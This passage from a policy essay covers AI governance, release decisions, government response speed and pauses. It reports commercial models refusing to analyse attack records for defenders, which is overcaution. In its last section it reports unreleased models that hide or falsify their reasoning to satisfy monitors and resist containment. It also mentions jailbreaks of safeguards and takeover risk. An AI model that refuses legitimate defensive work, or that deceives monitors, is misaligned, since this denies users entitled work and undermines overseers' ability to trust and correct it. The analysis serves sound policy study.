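In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the strong model's extra ability remained. For example, suppose the weaker model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with perfect training data. If the strong model scores 81% after learning from the weaker one, it has recovered 70% of the 30-point gap. With the team's best method, GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The method worked considerably less well for judging chatbot answers, a task closer to what developers need for alignment.

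Companies already use models to check other models and even safety arguments. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors people overlook, but if the reviewer has the same hidden flaw as the models under review, its approval is weak evidence of safety.

### Preparing people outside the AI companies

Other protections don't require any access to the model. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI, whichever system is involved. For example, a bank can phone customers on a number it already holds before it releases a large transfer. This stops a criminal who has cloned a customer's voice, whether the criminal used an American product or a free download. Offline backups help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash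 Kapoor put resilience at the centre of their policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

A related idea is to develop protective technology first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that societies that can't stop a dangerous technology can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In cybersecurity, the same model can find flaws and exploit them, so the order depends mainly on who gets to use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The public got Fable 5, which passed risky questions to a weaker model. A small group of security teams and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, through a programme Anthropic runs with the US government. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for the less restricted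 version of the newest model.

There is some evidence that defenders benefit. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as saying that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in the browser. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's searches. Firefox is probably safer than it was, but its defenders were evidently far from finding every flaw, and an attacker with a similar model could find the ones they missed.

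Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts how commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model it ran on its own computers. The company concluded that hosted models should keep their safeguards, but that security teams need their own vetted model for emergencies.

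The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread. The first models with a new capability are expensive, and few companies have them. Costs then fall, and other developers catch up. Toner argued in 2025 that trying to stop this spread indefinitely would fail, and that governments should use the interval to prepare. Governments don't need to predict when the capability will appear, because the buffer begins when it does.

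Defenders still need some idea of how long they have before downloadable models catch up with closed ones. Commey cites AISI's estimate that leading downloadable models perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI also estimated the cost of a long simulated attack at $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures come from one field and a small number of tests, and a capable model doesn't guarantee a successful attack. But a defender who needs a year to replace old equipment probably shouldn't count on having that long.

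### The PHP emergency

A case from October 2026 shows how short the time can be. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and reported two critical flaws to its maintainers. The maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out an attack before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK found no reports of widespread attacks by then (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*,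 2026).

So at least some attackers had a working method within five days of the fix. The outcome depended heavily on how quickly websites updated. If half of the sites that are still vulnerable update every two days, about 18% remain vulnerable after five days, but if half update every week, 61% remain vulnerable. Automatic updates, a current list of the software an organisation uses and a rehearsed plan for taking a site offline would all have helped, and none required anyone to foresee which flaw an AI model would find.

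This doesn't prove that adaptation works. The researchers happened to report the flaws, and criminals with access to the same models might have found them first and kept quiet. The absence of reported mass attacks also doesn't rule out a few careful, undetected ones. Still, defenders with AI found a serious weakness in very widely used software, and there was time to repair much of the damage the leak might have caused.

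### Open weights and the question of whom delay affects

Publishing a model's weights is one of the hardest decisions in AI to reverse, because the developer can't take them back. Withholding them leaves the option of publishing later. That favours caution, but waiting does harm if it mainly delays people who would have used the model for protection.

Commey models this with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, train a copy from its answers or use a foreign alternative. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software and have no special access. If the developer withholds the weights, each group has some chance per year of getting an adequate substitute. If a group gets one at a constant rate λ, the probability that it has one after t years is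 1 − exp(−λt).

In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. For opportunistic attackers, Commey considers a rate near zero. After one year the results are:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds | Increase if the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
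| Defenders without special access | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near zero | Almost 100 percentage points |

Under these assumptions, withholding a model delays defenders more than it delays the most skilled attackers, but it delays opportunistic attackers most of all, which may be enough to justify it. A developer gains little by withholding a model from spies who already have something similar, but may gain a great deal if the worry is thousands of amateurs. Similarly, experts can remove the safeguards on a published model, but those safeguards may still deter casual users.

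Commey also considers giving defenders the model first and publishing it later. This gives them a head start only if they install protections before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders need an average of 1/μ years to install protections, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's baseline μ of 2.5, which means defenders need about five months on average, a six-month window succeeds about 60% of the time and a one-year window about 70%. But if defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

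Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model permanently under the developer's control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the range and in 32.3% when Commey widened it. Nobody has measured most of the quantities used in the analysis, including how long real attackers take to find substitutes. The analysis is useful in practice because it makes developers name the people they expect to delay and explain why the delay would help.

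Governments can influence these rates but can't fully control them. American restrictions on chip exports may slow the training of a future Chinese model, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. Even a published model can be hard to use. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it, but recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which puts it out of reach of most amateurs and most small hospitals for now.

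### What these measures still assume

None of these measures requires a date for the next breakthrough. Each still relies on an assumption about attackers, overseers or time:

| Measure | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Independent reviewers can find errors in the argument | The developer controls the evidence, or one hidden flaw undermines several parts of it |
| Protection of weights | Theft is one of the attackers' best routes | Attackers can easily copy the model's abilities from its answers or download an equivalent |
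| Limited permissions | The limits work as staff believe they do | A configuration error, or a model that finds an unknown flaw |
| Tested shutdown | Somebody notices in time and can reach every copy | Slow detection, or copies on other people's computers |
| Training towards a standard | Good behaviour carries over to new situations | The model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test |
| Weaker judges | Checking is easier than doing | Errors that only an equally capable expert could see |
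| Resilience | People can absorb and repair the damage | Attacks on many essential services at once, or a pandemic |
| Adaptation buffer | Defenders finish before the capability spreads | Faster spread, or defenders who learn of it late |

Most of these assumptions concern the present, so people can test them without forecasting anything. A company can hire a team to try to steal its weights, and a regulator can order an unannounced shutdown drill. If a test exposes a weakness, the company can fix it before knowing which model would have exploited it. The tests need repeating with each new generation of models, because a sandbox that contained last year's agent may not contain this year's.

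Lead time is harder to test because it depends on how quickly other developers will catch up. Suppose a group of hospitals needs six months on average to install new protections. If attackers also need six months to find a substitute for a withheld model, Commey's formula gives the hospitals at best a 50% chance of finishing first. If attackers need only two months, the chance falls to 25%, however long the developer waits before publishing. The hospitals could restore the 50% chance by installing protections in two months, but much of that work, such as replacing machines that can't accept updates, has to happen before the dangerous capability appears.

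## When AI changes faster than institutions can correct mistakes

A hospital that needs six months to protect itself is in trouble if attackers need only two, and governments face the same kind of comparison. They can correct a mistake about AI before it does permanent damage only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from first warning to irreversible harm

The clock starts when evidence of the danger first exists, even if nobody has looked at it. Detection ends when the evidence reaches someone with the power to respond. Action ends when the response has taken effect everywhere it needs to, for example when every copy of a dangerous model has stopped running.

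Suppose the first warning comes when the best model is 14 points below a catastrophic level on Epoch's capabilities index. The gap and the response times below are invented, but the recent trend is a rise of 14 points a year.

| | Progress at 14 points a year | Progress at 42 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 2 months | 2 months |
| Time to decide | 4 months | 4 months |
| Time to act | 3 months | 3 months |
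| Total response | 9 months | 9 months |
| Time from warning to harm | 12 months | 4 months |
| Result | 3 months to spare | 5 months too late |

The government is equally competent in both columns. Two months for detection is close to the 54 days OpenAI may have needed to find the Medicare breach, and four months would be quick for a legislature. With these figures, correction fails once progress exceeds about 19 points a year, which is only a third faster than the recent trend.

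Progress may also speed up after the warning. If it starts at 14 points a year and the rate doubles every six months, the harm arrives after about seven and a half months. Officials who assumed a steady rate would think they had a year, and would finish six weeks after the harm began.

Improving one step may not be enough. In the fast case, a trigger rule agreed in advance could remove the four months spent deciding, but the remaining five months would still be too long. The government would also have to cut detection time to less than a month.

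The condition matters only for harm that people can't undo. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, but Hugging Face could repair its systems. Nobody can undo the deaths from a pandemic. How often governments will face the fast case depends on how quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory, and researchers disagree about that.

### Slow adoption or a fast feedback loop

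In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to correct mistakes. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they aren't predicting small effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Narayanan's slides on the same argument use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with a built-in model is the product. Some people have started making simple apps with such editors, but society has hardly begun to reorganise around software that each user can tailor.

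Adoption is slow because organisations have to change. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors, since they first had to rearrange their buildings and workforce. In medicine and other high-stakes fields, regulators and fear of liability slow adoption further, often for good reason. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a sepsis prediction tool that looked good in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on real hospital patients.

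This argument is about adoption, so a single strong or weak model is little evidence for or against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that people had started to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same reasoning, the proofs and test scores of 2026 don't refute their view. Some recent evidence supports it, since Hong and Naam both found that models do worse at real work than their test scores suggest.

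The other side expects AI to speed up its own development. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how this would work. AI companies use their models to debug code, design experiments and refine other models. The improved models then do more of this work, and years of expected progress might take months. Institutions that take three years to revise a law would be regulating technology that was already several generations out of date.

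The best evidence for this by late 2026 was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. If Christiano is right, a new statute that takes effect 18 months after it passes would come too late to reduce that risk.

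But research has its own bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, while the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, takes as long as before. The whole process would then be about 3.6 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). Even infinitely fast AI researchers could make it only five times faster unless they also found ways to run fewer experiments.

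*AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but still predicts that AI will change human life more than any earlier technology.

Both sides could be right, because they are mostly describing different settings. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, while an AI company can use the model for its own research without doing either. Criminals don't wait for approval either, and at least some attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within five days of the fix. So governments may have years to deal with harms that depend on wide adoption, such as the effects of AI on schools, but much less time to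 deal with dangers that begin inside an AI lab.

New evidence could still weaken either side's case. Narayanan and Kapoor's would be much weaker if banks and hospitals started handing important decisions to new models within months, without the usual testing, or if a model that nobody outside its developer had adopted caused a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild version of the second. The case for the feedback loop would be weaker if AI did most of a company's research for a year or two and the company's models improved no faster than before. A burst of progress followed by a return to the old rate would also suggest that the doubling at Anthropic was a one-time gain.

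### The day the government moved quickly

One remedy is to make governments faster, and the US government has shown it can move very fast. American and British officials had reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, which gave access to its ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

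At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By CEPA's account, less than 24 hours had passed since the complaint.

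On June 26 the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while customers could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

The government took about a day to decide and act, compared with seven months in the example above. If the danger was as serious as officials feared, that speed was valuable. But the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models, and outsiders couldn't judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that private, one-off orders leave industry and the public uninformed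 about the threat. A rival developer couldn't learn from the episode which safeguards would keep its own model available.

The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers the department relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which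 suggests that it didn't already have that power.

Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the authority plausible and the facts murky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more skeptical. Export rules don't treat showing a foreigner the compiled version of a program as an export, although an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay therefore questioned whether access to a model should count as an export just because someone might copy its abilities from its answers. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

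Some critics suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to applying export controls selectively to a company out of favour, with no published criteria. An article in War on the Rocks argues that whatever its motives, and even if the technical evidence was sound, the government had no trusted procedure for weighing that evidence and choosing a proportionate response.

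Aviation offers a better model for acting quickly. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar aircraft with a public order that named the affected planes and required inspections before they flew again. Airlines returned the first of them to service about three weeks later, so the grounding lasted roughly as long as Anthropic's suspension. But everybody knew what the problem was and what would end the grounding, and Congress had given the agency the power to ground planes long before the accident.

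### Standing powers and faster paperwork

Congress could give an AI regulator similar authority to suspend a model briefly on limited evidence. Suppose a suspension costs $100 million a week and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the warning is genuine. A two-week suspension would cost $200 million, which is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being genuine. A year-long suspension would cost $5.2 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 52%. An emergency order should therefore expire quickly unless the regulator presents stronger evidence, preferably to a judge. The order should also state publicly what the developer must fix, though officials may need to withhold the details of a flaw until someone has repaired it.

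Several proposals would create such standing powers. Kornbluh reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the largest developers to keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would make companies prove that the switch works and let the state order a dangerous model shut down. Neither plan requires legislators to predict which model will need to be shut down.

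The federal government has so far been more secretive. An executive order of June 2 directed agencies to develop a "voluntary" framework under which companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that this approach rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rule-making. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October, so the public didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. Companies can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and the next president can easily discard the framework.

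Officials could also use AI to work faster. If an agency received 20,000 comments on a proposed rule, reading them at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or two years of one person's work. A model could sort them in a day, and people could check a sample. It could also search developers' incident records and compare their safety frameworks with what they actually did. Companies would probably use AI too, to write longer submissions and file more lawsuits.

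AI can't shorten every step. Agencies give the public 60 days to comment so that people outside government have time to understand a proposal and object to it. Judges need time to hear both sides. Cutting these steps to match the pace of AI would make a government's rules somewhat less legitimate, and it would save no time if a court later struck the rules down. Regulators would also need to be careful about using a company's own model to decide whether the company had broken the law.

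### Making more time

The other remedy is to slow AI down, giving the same institutions more time to respond. The most sweeping American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

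In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. He hopes a narrower bill on this could attract Republicans in the next Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) finds that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The bill instead prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that models can already automate research. If so, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are using now. People could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

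Even if the bill's supporters intend to stop today's most advanced systems, a criminal law needs a clearer boundary, because programmers have used software to speed up AI research for decades. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model may work on its successors. This is easier to define and enforce, and it slows the feedback loop without banning the model from other uses.

Sanders has also tried to limit computing power. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes laws protecting the public. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better methods make training about three times as efficient each year. Together these raise effective computing power about 13.5-fold a year, so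 a hundredfold increase takes some 21 months. If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, it would take about 50 months. A moratorium on new data centres would cause a shorter delay, because companies could devote more of their existing computers to training, but researchers with fewer chips for experiments might also find improvements more slowly.

### Objections to a slowdown

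The usual objection is that rivals won't slow down. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits on releases could let Chinese companies win the competition to develop and sell models. The sponsors' answer is diplomacy, and Senator Bernie Sanders's office said the bill would direct the United States to seek agreements preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world.

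In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two rival companies would stop developing a technology that might destroy them both. The danger depends on whichever company is further ahead. Suppose another month of development raises a company's future profits by 3%. If that month carries a 1% risk of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. At a 5% risk, it would rather stop, but only if the rival stops too, because stopping alone would lose it customers without removing the danger. This fits the position of the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they favoured a pause if everybody else joined in.

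If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If they find out late, they may go further. Under certain conditions, the upper limit on the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay, so inspectors who detect a stop twice as quickly would about halve that limit. If monitoring is too slow, or if each company is fairly sure that the other is reckless, neither may ever stop.

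Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate. A company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped has a reason to let the rival stop first. A government could prevent this by ordering both to stop on the same day, but nobody has that authority over the United States and China.

Countries have difficulty verifying each other's AI development. Satellites can find large data centres, but the Centre for Future Generations points out that they can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless language model or developing military abilities. It fears that governments will agree on serious checks only after a serious incident. A limit on the number of chips or the electricity supply would be easier to check than a ban on a kind of research, but the limit, like a compute threshold, would have to fall as training methods improve.

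Within one country, inspectors can enter the buildings and read the records, so the bigger obstacle to a voluntary pause is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A safety motive may not excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason for engineers to agree not to compete on price. But each company can decide to pause by itself, and the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all, and antitrust is a much smaller problem for a pause that Congress orders.

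A pause also delays benefits. If a six-month pause postponed a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, 50,000 more people would die. Counting only lives, the pause would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.0006 percentage points. Almost any pause looks worthwhile by this calculation, which is a reason to distrust it. A bad pause could just as easily raise the chance of catastrophe by a similar amount, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Supporters need evidence that a particular pause would make people safer, such as a plan for what researchers will do with the time.

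The downside of a pause also depends on which activities it stops. If only frontier development paused, people could keep using existing models, and a year without better ones would sacrifice little at first if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is the bottleneck. They nevertheless argue, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. This concern applies more to a permanent ban than to a fixed-length pause, which legislators can let lapse.

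### Models that stay inside the company

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger ends when development stops and that companies can safely use what they have already built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) casts doubt on the second assumption. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, it reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. The sources describe these models as far stronger than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some researchers say the models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors.

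Some staff think researchers can solve the problem, and others want to stop training new models entirely. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use, though Anthropic conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

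The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models they describe, but their account fits the public evidence, including the unreleased model's part in the attack on Hugging Face and AISI's finding that agents are becoming harder to monitor. The capabilities of such models are less in doubt. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

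Rules aimed at release can do very little about a model that its developer never intends to release. The federal framework counts its 30 days back from a release date, so the period never begins if no release is planned. Blocking a release could even make matters worse, because the company could still use the model to develop the next one, where the feedback loop is strongest, while outside researchers would lose their chance to examine it. The company might also sell the results through specialised products in science or business without offering the model itself. Legislators would need to define release broadly enough to cover a product that relies on a hidden model.

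A regulator with power over releases has some leverage. It could refuse to approve a company's new products if the company hadn't kept proper records of its internal models. This leverage works while the company needs to sell AI to the public, and weakens if the company can earn enough by using its best models itself.

Other rules apply before release. The Sanders–Casar bill covers internal deployment. As Kornbluh describes it, the bill from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would require its tests before broad use inside the company as well as before release. Even the June order, despite its faults, applied inside Anthropic because it covered foreign employees. Legislators would have to decide how much use counts as broad, distinguishing a few safety researchers who need access to test a model from a thousand copies writing the company's code.

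If a company starts using a model the day after it sends California a quarterly summary of internal risk, the state could wait about three months for a summary that covers the model, which is most of the four months available in the fast example. Newsom's advisers propose that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest laboratories continuously. This could cut the delay to days if the auditors see the same records as the company's own safety staff and can call on someone with the power to stop the model.
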